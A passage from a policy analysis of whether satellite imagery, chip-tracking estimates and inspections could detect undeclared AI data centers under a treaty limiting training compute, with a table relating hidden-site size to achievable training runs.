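The other 54% is not hidden either. Epoch AI searches for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that it could be missing many data centers below 100 MW, and that together they could hold significant capacity. At current efficiency, 100 MW of IT power supports 79,000 to 124,000 H100-equivalents (own calculation), roughly ten times the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly findable. A treaty body with more staff could find much smaller sites, but nobody has yet shown how small.

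Epoch AI also reports that some large data centers, including those built to Amazon's standard design, have no obvious cooling fans outside, even though they can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. At least some sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents therefore lack the main feature that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as the chips in each building draw more power.

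Satellites may be more useful for checking declarations than for finding secret sites. Epoch AI estimates IT power from the number and size of cooling units, and says its estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes sites in Ajman and Memphis where images contradicted company announcements.

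Even with an error of that size, an estimate from above would expose an owner who declares 10,000 H100-equivalents at a site built for 50,000. But a site that looks like 10,000 could have 7,000 or 14,000 (own calculation), and uncertainty about which chips are inside would widen that range. To enforce the line, inspectors would have to visit the sites near it.

### What a hidden site could train

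The table puts undeclared sites of each size on the 100-day yardstick.

| Undeclared site (H100-equivalents) | Operations in 100 days | Similar or smaller known training run | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 × 10^23 | GPT-3 | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 8.5 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 8.5 × 10^25 | GPT-4.5 | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 8.5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | 117 days |

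(All times and totals are own calculations.)

A reasonable upper limit for planning is a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. With Blackwell chips, it would need 100 to 116 MW, including cooling, and cost about $3.1 billion at Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (own calculations). A government could afford that, but the site would use more than twice the 50 MW that Epoch AI considers enough for a small city such as Albany, New York, and its owner would have to divert that many chips to one place without anyone reporting it. The untraced stock could supply several such sites, although most of it probably belongs to ordinary small owners.

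*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is more optimistic about detection than Koopmanschap and Barten. It estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because of customer records and because most chips are in enormous data centers. If that share applied to the world's 42 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1.5% would be 630,000, enough for 54 runs of 10^26 operations in 100 days (own calculation).

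The plan also relies on that percentage within each country, which seems too high for China. China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled, and 1.5% of the total is 27,000. Even if owners declared every other chip, searchers would have to find about 96% of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5% overall (own calculations). Suppliers' records show where smuggled chips were supposed to go, which is often not where they are. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they "continue to have substantial uncertainty".

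A site with 27,000 H100-equivalents could complete just over two runs of 10^26 operations in 100 days, but would take more than a year to reach 10^27 (own calculations). If searchers did manage to find sites of this size, they could support a ban at 10^27 operations fairly well. They would support a ban at 10^26 only weakly, because a site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents could break it in four months. Bans at 10^25 or 10^24 would depend almost entirely on owners' declarations, sales records and informers.

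All of these limits would become less protective as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if a treaty body tracks all new chips, it needs to search for hidden ones only once, at the start, because a hidden site can't grow afterward. But the site's existing chips would keep working, and if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents could do after two years what would take 90,000 today (own calculation). Aguirre's proposal would let the treaty's agency lower its limits in response, but that would not make the hidden site easier to find.
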